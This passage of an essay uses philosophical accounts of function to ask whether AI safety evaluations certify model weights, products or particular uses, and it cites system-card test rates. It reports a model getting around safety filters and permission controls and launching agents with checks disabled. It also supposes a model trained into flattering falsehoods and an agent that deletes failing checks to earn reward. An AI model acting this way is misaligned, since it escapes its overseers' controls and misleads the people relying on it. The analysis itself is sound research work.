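# Do safety evaluations certify a model or a particular use of it?

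## Models, products and uses: what a safety evaluation examines

A safety evaluation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system under set conditions, and people use the result to judge how much harm the system is likely to cause. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and private laboratories run them too. The results then support decisions made well outside the test conditions, such as a company's decision to sell a product, a hospital's decision to buy it, or a regulator's decision to leave it on the market. Each decision relies on a certificate in a broad sense, meaning an official or unofficial claim, based on an evaluation, that something is safe enough.

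A safety certificate could be about a model, a product built on it or one use of that product, and it is often unclear which. For example, the tester may have examined a model with almost nothing around it, while a hospital buys a product with instructions, filters and a user interface, and its staff use it for a task the tester never considered. All of these may go by the same model's name. A result that supports a claim about one of them may give little support to claims about the others.

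### Weights, scaffolds and uses

Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text in reply. Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights and the network's design determine how probable each possible response to an input is, and most products choose among likely words partly at random. A developer can copy the weights exactly, like any other file.

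People interact with the weights only through a scaffold, which is everything a developer puts around them: the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's first message), memory, tools such as a web browser, filters that block some requests or replies, and the interface. The weights and scaffold together make a configured system, a product that someone can run. The deployment context is who uses the configured system, for what task and under what oversight. A use is a configured system employed in a stated deployment context. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make the same distinctions in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, and treat a deployed system's behaviour as depending on weights, scaffolding and context together.

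According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights. Fable is open to the general public and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The pair released in November follows the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model", so a buyer who asks whether "Claude 5.2" is safe has not specified which product they mean.

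### What a test consists of

A typical evaluation has a set of prompts or tasks, a rule for scoring each response, and a rate that summarizes the scores. The scorer may be a person, a program with an answer key, or a second language model using a rubric that describes what a response must contain to earn each grade.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the same Fable and Mythos 5.1 weights produced different results depending on how they were deployed. The testers sent requests that were harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. They counted a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the harm requested. The harmless rate was 94.67% with no system prompt through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. It was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat site, with a near-final version of the site's system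 prompt. The model therefore let through about one harmful request in 19 through the API and one in 213 on the chat site. The system prompt also raised the refusal rate on sensitive but legitimate requests from zero to 0.34%.

Neither figure quite describes the system the public uses, because Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, such as probes that monitor conversations in real time. So there are at least three configurations, and published rates for two of them.

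Even a "bare" test is a test of weights under some settings, because nobody can run weights without any. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments to outside testers, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It advises testers to record the provider, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, and whether safeguards were on or off.

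### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluations fall into two kinds. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software. A propensity test measures what it tends to do, such as flattering the user or deceiving its overseers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its programme on this division and recommends that developers find out whether a model is capable of extreme harm, and then whether it has the propensity to cause it.

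*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. So a model may have a capability but score low because the prompt was clumsy or the model refused. Testers therefore use elicitation, varying the instructions and settings until the model shows what it can do. Testing this way deliberately departs from the conditions of ordinary use.

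Propensities have a different shape, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give it a mathematical form. The standard model of capability, which comes from the theory of school and psychological tests, puts the chance of success on a task at

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure. The authors accordingly multiply two such curves, one for a lower limit b₁ and one for an upper limit b₂:

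P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the result so that success is certain midway between the limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve goes to 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary capability formula. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays the most on average, at $15. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both earn less on average.

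In tests on six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. This matters for certification because the acceptable range for a propensity depends on the task. The same degree of caution can fall within that range for one job and outside it for another, so evaluators can't judge a measured tendency good or bad until they know the job. The tendency also changes with the scaffold. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a follow-up that adds further traits, describes a method in which testers use system prompts to move a model up and down each scale.

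Safety also differs from alignment. Safety means a low risk of harm, while alignment means that a system's aims and conduct fit what people want. Shevlane and colleagues call tests of the propensity to do harm "alignment evaluations", but a system can have one property without the other. A system that tries to work out the correct drug dose but makes an arithmetic error is unsafe through incompetence, a risk that they set aside as a separate problem. A system with bad aims and very little ability may do no harm.

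### One set of weights in three products

Suppose that a company sells the same weights in three products. The first is a homework tutor for children, with instructions to give hints before answers and a filter on adult subjects. The second is a drug-dose assistant for nurses, with access to the hospital's list of medicines, and a nurse confirms each dose. The third is an agent, a system that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal and decides for itself how to proceed. It installs updates and repairs faults through an account on a company's servers, and no one checks each command. All three buyers receive the same test report on the weights, which contains the results that Anthropic published for the bare API.

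The tutor's buyer will look for the section on child safety. In single exchanges, 99.90% of the model's responses were harmless. In longer conversations, where a simulated user pushed towards a harmful goal, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases on the bare API and in 100% on claude.ai. These results are useful, but the behaviour Anthropic describes there is narrower than the heading suggests, as it concerns requests about the sexual abuse of children, grooming tactics and child marriage. A school also wants to know how the tutor treats a ten-year-old who is upset, or who believes every wrong answer. The perfect score on claude.ai may not carry over to the tutor, because that site is for adults and the tutor has a different system prompt.

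The report is even less relevant to the nurses. The rate at which a model refuses harmful requests is almost no evidence of whether the doses it gives are correct. A model may even score better by behaving in ways that are wrong for a ward. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model declined to name an injection dose that the user had asked for, then described how to make an injection safer. The company's strict grading marked down many replies of this kind for their procedural detail. That strictness is defensible on a public chat site, but the nurses' product exists to supply doses and safe ways to inject them.

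The scaffold also matters in clinical products. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two products built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about history, current medicines and allergies before it answers. A hospital cannot use a test of the model alone to tell which of these products it has bought.

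The agent's buyer has a different worry, because the chat tests score what the model writes, while the agent does harm through the commands it runs. Anthropic tests agents separately and also monitors the use of its models inside the company. In that internal use, it found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, and very rare cases in which the model launched further agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. That rate is low for a chat assistant, but an agent producing 100,000 outputs a month at just under that rate could still do such a thing nine times a month, and a single incident may be enough to do harm on the buyer's servers.

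The report still has some value for the three buyers. If it also records that the underlying model can write working attacks on software, each buyer has bought that ability along with the product, behind whatever filters the scaffold supplies. But the report is much better evidence on some points than on others, and readers cannot tell which from its headline rate.

### What a certificate could be about

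A safety evaluation could certify a model's weights. The certificate would apply to every copy and lapse only when the developer trained the model further. This is appealing in practice because one round of tests would cover many products. But if the certificate guarantees behaviour, it is also the most ambitious of the three claims, since it covers every scaffold that anyone might build and every person who might use the result.

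A certificate could also cover the configured system, meaning the tutor as shipped, with its instructions and its filter. Such a certificate would lapse when the developer rewrote the system prompt or added a tool. Gringras (2026) observes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that safety benchmarks usually test bare models, and concludes from experiments with several scaffolds that each configuration needs its own test. This is expensive because developers change scaffolds far more often than they retrain models. Their customers also build scaffolds that the developer never sees.

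The last thing an evaluation might examine is the use, such as the tutor helping ten-year-olds with homework under a teacher's supervision. The best reason to examine it is that the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected replies from three leading models to questions about health and money, and had another model rate their safety on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, this judge rated the replies at about 5, "safe". When it rated the same replies for highly vulnerable users, such as people with low income, chronic illness and little support, the score fell to about 3, "somewhat unsafe". The researchers did not validate the judge against human experts on a large scale, and they warn against relying on the exact numbers. Still, the replies were the same in both cases,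 so nothing about the weights or the scaffold could explain the drop.

Some public bodies have moved their tests in this direction. The US standards agency NIST (2024) planned its ARIA pilot to study "the combined system of models and people" rather than the model alone. The pilot combined ordinary model tests with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and field tests with human users (NIST, 2025). The drawback is that testers must find or imagine the users, and a certificate for one group of users does not cover another.

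Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that people match each claim to the level at which they gathered the evidence: the model, its single responses, its longer interactions, or the system at work in an organisation. This is a sound rule for reporting, and model tests are still useful under it. However, it does not settle which level a buyer or regulator should ask about.

### Function and malfunction

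That choice depends partly on what the thing under test is for, which philosophers call its function. A heart's function is to pump blood, and the noise it makes is a by-product. Only something with a function can malfunction, as a heart does when it stops pumping. Safety is broader than proper function, since a sharp knife can injure someone while working perfectly. But judging a product safe enough nearly always includes a view of what would count as a failure, and that view varies among the three products. Refusing to state a dose is a failure in the nurses' assistant but proper in the children's tutor, though the same weights produce both refusals. Whether the weights malfunctioned depends on where functions come from. If a thing's history fixes its function, the weights may have a single function, acquired in training, in all three products. If the users' intentions fix it, the tutor,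 the assistant and the agent each have their own function.

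## Function as history: what a model was trained to do

On the etiological account, a thing's function depends on its causal history. Philosophers developed the account largely to explain the functions of organs without relying on a creator's plan. It has to explain why the heart's function is pumping blood and not making a noise, even though the noise is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope.

Larry Wright proposed an answer in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives his analysis of "the function of X is Z" as two conditions:

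1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence (or result) of X's being there.

A heart's noise results from the heart's being there, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a noise. Wright meant the analysis to apply very widely, and critics attacked it for that. If a tree falls across the only road a crew could use to reach and remove it, the tree is still there because it blocks the road, and the blockage results from the tree's being there, but blocking roads is not the tree's function.

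Later versions avoid such cases by requiring a particular kind of history. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. This definition also explains how a trait's effect can account for the trait's existence. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) gives the example of zebra stripes, which probably deter biting flies. Earlier zebras whose stripes kept flies away left more offspring, so today's zebras have stripes. The effect of today's stripes on flies plays no part in this explanation.

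Ruth Millikan, who coined the term "proper function", wanted a definition that also covered tools, words and customs. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, restates the one she had published in 1984. Roughly, a thing A has the proper function F if either of these holds:

1. A is a copy of earlier things, or a copy of a copy. Those things actually did F, partly thanks to the properties that A shares with them, and A exists because they did.
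2. A is the product of something that itself had the function of doing F, and that normally does F by producing things like A.

A derived proper function is a function that something gets from whatever produced it. For example, an antibody against a virus that no ancestor encountered has a derived proper function, because the immune system's function is to fight infections by making such antibodies.

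Neander and Millikan disagree about what kind of definition this is. William Harvey described the heart's function in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection, so critics say that selection can't be part of what "function" means. Neander replies that she is analysing the concept that biologists use. Millikan offers a theory of what functions turn out to be, as chemists did for water, rather than an analysis of the word. If she is right, whether training gives a model a function depends on whether training is the same sort of process as the ones that gave hearts and can openers theirs, and has little to do with how engineers talk about their models.

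### Malfunction and normal conditions

Millikan's main argument for looking to history is that things can have functions they are unable to perform. A broken can opener is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Its ancestry can explain this, but its present abilities can't. On Robert Cummins's rival account, a part's function is its contribution to what a larger system can do, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. On Millikan's account, a function also doesn't have to be performed often. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, though that is their function.

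A function therefore sets a standard that a thing may fail to meet, but not a moral standard. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru discusses the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*. If it changes an infected mouse's behaviour because the change helps the parasite spread, then the function of the change is to spread the parasite, however bad that is for the mouse. A trained model could likewise do harm by performing its etiological function perfectly.

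A thing may also fail because conditions aren't normal, without being defective. Millikan's desk lamp lights up when someone presses the switch, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Normal conditions are hard to identify without looking at history. Millikan concludes that they are something like the conditions in which a creature's ancestors lived when their behaviour actually helped them survive. They can't be average conditions, because most of the universe is cold and nearly empty, and being under water is normal for a shark but not for a mouse. For a trained model, the equivalent of those ancestral conditions would be its training conditions.

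### Whether training is selection

Several philosophers have applied the etiological account to neural networks. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, a number that measures the model's errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that tuning with human feedback gives some models the kind of causal history that lets their internal states refer to the world. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract that opposes the approach, also lists Butlin (2023) as a supporter. These philosophers all want to explain how a network's internal states could represent anything. They do not discuss safety certificates, so the applications below go beyond their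 arguments.

In evolution, many variants live side by side and some leave more descendants than others, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single set of weights. At each step, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights in a direction that should lower it.

This matters less on broader versions of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson accepts differential retention within one lifetime in place of differential reproduction. Training seems to involve such retention, since patterns in the weights that lower the loss tend to survive later steps, while those that raise it tend to disappear. The fit is closer in reinforcement learning, where the model produces various answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Under Millikan's definition, weights can also have a derived function without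 any competition, because they are the product of a training program that developers built to get a useful model. It is therefore reasonable to say that training can give weights a function, though it is harder to say which one.

### What training selects

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given those before it, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) sets out:

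ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ∏ ρ(xₖ | x₀ … xₖ₋₁),

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training lowers the loss by making the actual text more probable.

Predicting text accurately can require a model to repeat errors. If 70 of every 100 texts on some question repeat a popular error and 30 give the right answer, a model that gives the error a probability of 0.7 and the right answer 0.3 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. A model that gives the right answer 0.9 and the error 0.1 has a loss of about 1.64. Training therefore favours the model that repeats the error as often as the texts do. If the function of pretrained weights is to predict text, repeating the error is not a malfunction.

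Post-training changes what the developer rewards. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people pick the best of four answers to a prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and the developers then tune the language model to score well with it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI combined a similar method with examples of good answers written by the raters. People preferred the outputs of the resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tuned models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text.

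That is good evidence that training for approval can make a model more truthful. But approval and truthfulness rose together, so the evidence does not show which one the training selected for.

### Flattery: malfunction or function?

The two can differ. Suppose that during post-training, users confidently state false things and the model sometimes agrees with them. The raters don't notice the mistakes and prefer the agreeable answers, so training makes such answers more common. Later, a nurse types the wrong dose into the drug-dose assistant and asks whether it is right, and the assistant says it is.

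*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts a version of this problem from the philosophy of biology, which Jerry Fodor raised as an objection in 1990. If flies are the only small, dark, flying things in a frog's surroundings, catching flies and catching small, dark, flying things have contributed equally to the survival of frogs. Selection alone does not seem to settle which one the frog's tongue is for. True answers and approved answers coincide in the same way in most of a model's training.

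The model's case is easier in one respect, because truth and approval diverged during training and the model was rewarded for approval. The raters' choices were the reward model's only source of information about the truth. Under Millikan's clause about copies and past performance, the agreeable tendency has the function of winning approval, because that is why it survived. The assistant that confirms the wrong dose is therefore doing what training selected it to do.

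Millikan's clause about products gives a different answer, that the assistant malfunctions. The developers built the training program to produce a model that tells the truth, so the weights have the derived function of telling the truth. The raters who missed the mistake were a fault in production, like a worn machine that makes can openers with blunt blades. Millikan says that producers working in abnormal conditions may make things that can't perform their functions.

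Neither clause overrides the other, and Millikan allows a thing to have several proper functions. The false answer probably performs one function of the weights and fails to perform another. A developer who says that a model "works as trained" and a critic who calls it broken can both be right, but neither description changes the risk to the patient.

The same reasoning covers reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. Suppose developers reward the agent from the earlier example whenever its repaired software passes automatic checks, and in training it sometimes passes by deleting the check that fails. If this earned rewards, the tendency to delete checks survived because it worked, so it counts as a function under the copying clause. The case is less clear for a trick that first appears after training, because that trick was never rewarded. It has a selected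 function only as an instance of some wider tendency, such as making checks pass by any means. As with the frog, the record of rewards may fit several descriptions of that tendency.

If the raters in a safety evaluation have the same blind spots as the raters in training, they will also count flattering falsehoods as successes. The evaluation will then measure how well the model performs the function that training selected, and a high score will be no evidence that its answers are true.

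### Functions for parts of a network

Hurshman (2024) doubts that the parts of an opaque network get functions from their makers. As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports the argument, engineers do not know what these parts do, so they lack the beliefs they would need to give them functions by intention. If the argument is right, a developer may not be able to settle the matter by finding the part that produces flattery and asking what it is for.

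The etiological account avoids this difficulty, since the heart acquired its function without anyone understanding it. If training kept a part because it raised the reward, the part has a function, even if no engineer has noticed it. But it is hard to establish why training kept a part. A researcher who switches the part off and sees the flattery stop has learned what it does now, but not why it was kept. The researcher would also need earlier versions of the weights and some record of which answers earned rewards.

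*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* questions whether that history is worth having. People who study a network's internal workings mostly want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use it for, and a part's role in those tasks may differ from the role that training stabilised. The abstract therefore favours functions that depend on what people design, deploy or use a system to do. The objection is strong when the aim is to predict failures, but even then a tester can use the history to decide which failures to look for, such as agreement with confident users.

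### Duplicates, copies and descendants

The best-known test of the etiological account is Swampman, a creature that Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. It forms by accident in a swamp as a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. Millikan considers a similar double and accepts that its heart has no proper function, because the heart is not a copy of anything and nothing with a function produced it. In her words, the creature "falls under no norms", so none of its parts can be defective. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to deceive people. *Making AI Intelligible* calls a related result, that the creature's states would have no content, arguably a bad one.

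A chance duplicate of a model would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights exactly. Such a match is extremely unlikely, because even for a fairly small model with a billion 16-bit weights, the number of possible files has about 4.8 billion digits. Given the same scaffold and settings, the duplicate would give every response with the same probability as the original. Its test results would differ from the original's only by chance, and it would be just as dangerous to a patient. But on Millikan's account, it would have no function and could not malfunction.

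An evaluation of behaviour can't directly measure etiological function, because it can't distinguish a model that has such a function from one that has none. But Millikan says that in the actual world, having the right abilities is a reliable sign of having the right history, as the colour of litmus paper is a sign of acidity. Someone who trusts a model because of its training reasons in the opposite direction, from history to present behaviour. That inference is often reasonable, but testers can check the behaviour itself.

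Real descendants of a model raise harder questions than imaginary duplicates do:

- **Distilled models.** In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of an older one. The new weights are not copies of the old, though the behaviour partly is. If the older model makes a mistake and the new one reproduces it, the new model has succeeded at imitation and failed at whatever the older model was for.
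- **Merged models.** A developer can also combine two models by averaging their weights. Training selected each of the originals, but no step of training ever rewarded the average. On Millikan's copying clause, the merged model inherits a function only if it keeps the properties that earned the originals their rewards, and averaging may destroy them.
- **Exact copies sold for a new task.** These are the clearest case of inheritance, because a copied file is a reproduction in the plainest sense. The homework tutor, the dose assistant and the server agent all start with the functions that the weights acquired in training.

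The copies need not keep the same functions, however. Feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, and later because they kept animals warm or helped them to fly. Capraru points out that ostrich wings have lost the function of flight, though they exist partly because the wings of distant ancestors were good for flying. A model's functions could also change, even if its weights stay the same. If hospitals buy more copies of the dose assistant because the first copies gave correct doses, the later copies exist because of that success, and giving correct doses becomes one of their functions. Critics of the etiological account complain that it is vague about when a trait gains or loses a function, and that complaint applies here too, since no particular number of sales would mark the change.

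### Whether alignment travels with the weights

The etiological account can seem to support certifying weights once for every product, because a copy takes its history with it. Laid out in steps, the argument would be:

1. Training selected the weights for behaving as people want, so behaving that way is their function.
2. Every exact copy shares that training history, and therefore that function.
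3. A thing with a function performs it unless it malfunctions.
4. Tests have shown that the weights rarely malfunction.
5. So every copy will nearly always behave as people want, whatever product it runs in.

The claim about copies is sound but limited, since later sales may add functions that did not come from training. The claim about what training selected is much weaker, because raters reward answers they like, and those answers may not be true or good for a patient.

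A thing can also fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. A lamp may fail to light under water even though it isn't broken. Likewise, a model with no defect in its weights may fail because its new task is unlike anything in its training. Tutoring children may be close to the tasks in the model's post-training, while operating an unsupervised account on a company's servers may not be.

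A low failure rate in a test depends partly on the test conditions. In Anthropic's tests, the Fable and Mythos 5.1 weights let through far more harmful requests on the bare API than on the chat site. Their training history was the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference.

Training still gives some reason to expect good behaviour from any copy of the model in conditions like those of its training, provided that the raters rewarded the right things. Developers can widen those conditions by training on many kinds of users, instructions and tools. A buyer who wanted to rely on this would need to know what the training covered and how the raters judged the model's behaviour, which a list of test scores does not include.

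## Function as present capacity: what a model contributes to a system

A buyer who can't get a record of a model's training can still observe what the model does now. On the dispositional (or causal-role) account, present abilities determine a thing's function, which is what it can contribute to a capacity of the system that contains it, whatever its history. Cummins (1975) gave this account its standard form in *Functional Analysis*.

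### Cummins's definition

Cummins appealed to the heart's function to explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. He thought earlier philosophers had been wrong to use functions to explain why a part exists, such as why animals have hearts. One of his examples is the contractile vacuole, which removes excess water from single-celled freshwater organisms. Some marine species also have one, although they have the opposite problem. Cummins says that the vacuole is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, but that its function differs.

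His definition has five parts. Let x be an item, s the system that contains it, φ something that x does, and ψ the capacity of s that someone wants to explain. A is an analytical account, which explains ψ by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they work together, as a flow chart does. Then x has the function of φ-ing in s, relative to A, exactly when:

1. x is capable of φ-ing in s; and
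2. A gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of how s can ψ, and x's capacity to φ in s is part of that explanation.

In the heart example, x is the heart, s is the circulatory system, ψ is transporting materials, φ is pumping, and A is the usual physiological explanation. The heart can pump, and the explanation relies on its pumping, so pumping is its function. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise does not help explain transport. Cummins allows that if the regular thump helped explain a psychological disposition, the heart would function as a noise-maker relative to that explanation.

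He makes the same point about an assembly line that makes several products. A worker's function in making one product may be to use a skill that is irrelevant to making another.

### A model inside a product

Cummins was mainly interested in brains, organisms and societies, though he mentions that the real and intended functions of complex computers may differ. Applying his definition to trained weights goes beyond his paper, but his kind of analysis suits a product built on a language model well, because engineers have already divided the work among the product's parts.

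Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, contains more than one model. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The product passes the requests they flag to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the main model answers the rest. In an account of the product's capacity to help the public without giving much help to attackers, the classifiers' function is to detect risky requests, and the main model's function is to answer ordinary ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so the product's safety depends partly on the limits of its back-up model.

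Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If s is now Mythos 5 and ψ is its capacity to help defenders find weaknesses in important software, the explanation relies on the weights' ability to discover and exploit flaws. The weights have that ability in Fable 5 too, but it does not help explain how Fable helps the public, and the classifiers are meant to keep people from using it. The weights therefore have a function in Mythos that they lack in Fable.

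On this account, a set of weights has a function only relative to a system and a capacity of that system. Their function is to give hints in the homework tutor from the earlier example, to state doses in the nurses' assistant, and to choose commands in the server agent. Cummins also requires that the item be capable of its task *in the system*. A test of the bare weights shows what they can do in the tester's set-up. Weights that answer dosage questions well there may answer them badly in a product that supplies an out-of-date list of medicines.

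### Propensities and natural habitats

In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) object that theories like Cummins's make functions depend on people's interests. A kidney would have one function for an anatomist and another for a chef, whereas biologists assume that organs would have their functions even if nobody had studied them. Like Cummins, they define function without referring to the past, but they recognise fewer functions. On their view, a trait has a function if and only if it gives a creature a propensity that improves its chances of survival.

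An object can have a propensity, such as fragility, without ever displaying it. Most bees never use their stings, but a sting still has a function. On the propensity view, a useful new trait has its function from the start, whereas on the selected-effects view it must first contribute to survival.

Bigelow and Pargetter define functions relative to a creature's natural habitat, because the same trait may help in one climate and kill in another. For an organ, the habitat is the rest of a healthy body. A healthy organ among failing ones keeps its function because it would aid survival if the others were working. When the environment changes suddenly, people go on treating the old one as the natural habitat for a while before switching to the new one. Bigelow and Pargetter accept that this switch has no exact date.

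Alvin Plantinga objected to this reference to health in 1993, arguing that a habitat of healthy, functioning organs already involves the idea of proper function, which the theory was supposed to explain. A developer who certified a model as safe "in any properly working product" would be making a similarly circular argument, because the buyer wants to know whether the product works properly with that model inside it.

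Bigelow and Pargetter tentatively extend their theory to artefacts, suggesting that an artefact's function is an effect that makes people likely to select it. This depends on the ideas people have when they select the artefact, which may differ from the original designer's. If hospitals now choose a model because it states doses correctly, doing so is one of its functions, whatever its developer intended.

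Cummins had already argued against tying functions to survival. Suppose that flying stopped helping pigeons survive as a species, perhaps because they had plenty of food and no predators. He thinks their wings would still have the function of enabling flight, since flight would still need explaining. Bigelow and Pargetter would say that the wings had lost this function once people counted the new surroundings as the natural habitat. Cummins's broader notion is more useful for finding what could go wrong in safety testing, because it covers abilities that no legitimate buyer wants. Bigelow and Pargetter's narrower notion is closer to what a buyer means by asking whether a product works.

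### Whether anything can have a function

Cummins's definition may be too broad. Millikan points out that under it, clouds would have the function of making rain, since rain helps explain how the soil stays moist enough for plants to grow. Clouds do play that role in the water cycle, but they have no purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives another example, from Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt helps explain how the pipe controls the flow of liquid, so it seems to acquire a function by accident.

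Cummins replies that functional explanations are most worthwhile when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, and when the parts need a complex organisation to produce it. The dirt meets all three conditions poorly, because blocking a flow is hardly simpler than controlling one. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp cut-off. Davies (2001) proposed a firmer limit, allowing functions only in hierarchically organised systems. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this excludes effects such as the heartbeat's shaking of the breastbone, which contributes nothing to any larger capacity of the body.

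Neither limit excludes the uses of a language model that worry safety testers. Suppose fraudsters build a program around a language model that finds likely victims, writes each a personal message and answers their replies. This program combines many simpler capacities, organised at several levels. Writing convincing messages is therefore a function of the model's weights in the fraudsters' system by Cummins's standard, and probably by Davies's.

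It is better to accept this result than to look for a definition that avoids it. Attributing a causal-role function to something describes what it contributes without approving of it. Testers can use the account to list harmful systems in which the weights might play a part. It helps regulators less, because it treats the fraudsters' program and the homework tutor alike. Regulators have to use other grounds, such as what the seller offers the product for or how bad the possible harm is, to decide which systems a certificate should cover.

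### Whether a thing can fail at its function

Cummins's definition also seems to leave no room for malfunction, which is Millikan's main complaint about it. By that definition, a heart that can't pump has lost the function of pumping, so it can't be failing at it. The same reasoning is awkward when applied to safety, because a filter that blocked nothing would lack the function of filtering and so couldn't be called broken.

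Cummins largely accepts the consequence. He grants that people may say a device has the function of preventing accidents even though it can't prevent any, but he takes them to be talking about what someone intended. Davies holds that natural traits cannot malfunction at all, and that people call some of them defective because similar traits have led them to expect more. Amundson and Lauder (1994) reply to the related worry of how a useless heart can still count as a heart. They argue that anatomists can classify it by its structure and ancestry, without mentioning its function. This answers the worry but doesn't explain why anything is wrong with the heart.

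In 2023 a defender of dispositional functions answered differently, arguing that the objection depends on an ambiguity in "capable of". A doctor may say that a failing heart is incapable of pumping efficiently but curable, meaning that it could pump efficiently with medication or surgery. Both can be true because the heart lacks the capacity to pump efficiently as it is but has the capacity to do so with treatment. It keeps the function of pumping because its pumping still explains how well the blood circulates, which is also why its weakness matters.

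The 2023 reply makes this precise by separating three features of any capacity. The manifestation, M, is what happens when the thing exercises the capacity. The triggering conditions, T, are the circumstances that bring this about, and the basis conditions, B, are what must already be true for the thing to have the capacity. Two capacities belong to the same class when

M₁ = M₂ and T₁ ∪ B₁ = T₂ ∪ B₂.

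Capacities in the same class have the same manifestation and need the same conditions overall, but a condition may be a trigger for one and part of the basis for another. For example, two otherwise identical rockets, one with fuel and one without, will both launch given fuel and the press of a button. Fuel is part of the basis of the fuelled rocket's capacity to launch, but it is a trigger for the empty rocket's capacity. A functional explanation covers the whole class of capacities. To define malfunction, someone picks a standard capacity from the class, with triggers T*. An item malfunctions if it has the function but always needs every trigger in T* and at least one more.

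This is a good reply to the claim that causal-role functions make malfunction impossible, but it leaves open which standard to use. The choice of T* could rest on statistics, evolutionary history, a designer's intentions or people's attitudes. A choice based on statistics alone would face Millikan's objection to average conditions. If spammers ran most copies of a model, the average conditions of its use would be a poor standard for judging a copy used in a hospital.

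### What "can refuse" leaves out

The claim that a model can refuse harmful requests has the same gap, because it includes the manifestation but not the triggers. The model may refuse a plainly worded request in English but comply when the request is in another language, comes late in a long conversation, or is hidden in a document that an agent has to read. The claim also omits how often the model refuses. A model that refuses one harmful request in a hundred can refuse, but a product that depends on its refusals needs a much higher rate. A more complete claim would be that, with a named system prompt and settings, the model refused 99 of 100 requests of a stated kind, all in English and each sent as the first message of a conversation.

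In the Anthropic tests described earlier, the same weights let through fewer harmful requests with the chat site's system prompt than with none. For the weights alone, that prompt is one of the triggers for the more reliable refusals, but for the chat site it is part of the basis, because the site always supplies it. A company that builds on the bare weights but relies on the chat site's result is trusting a test that included a prompt its own product lacks.

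### One refusal habit in two products

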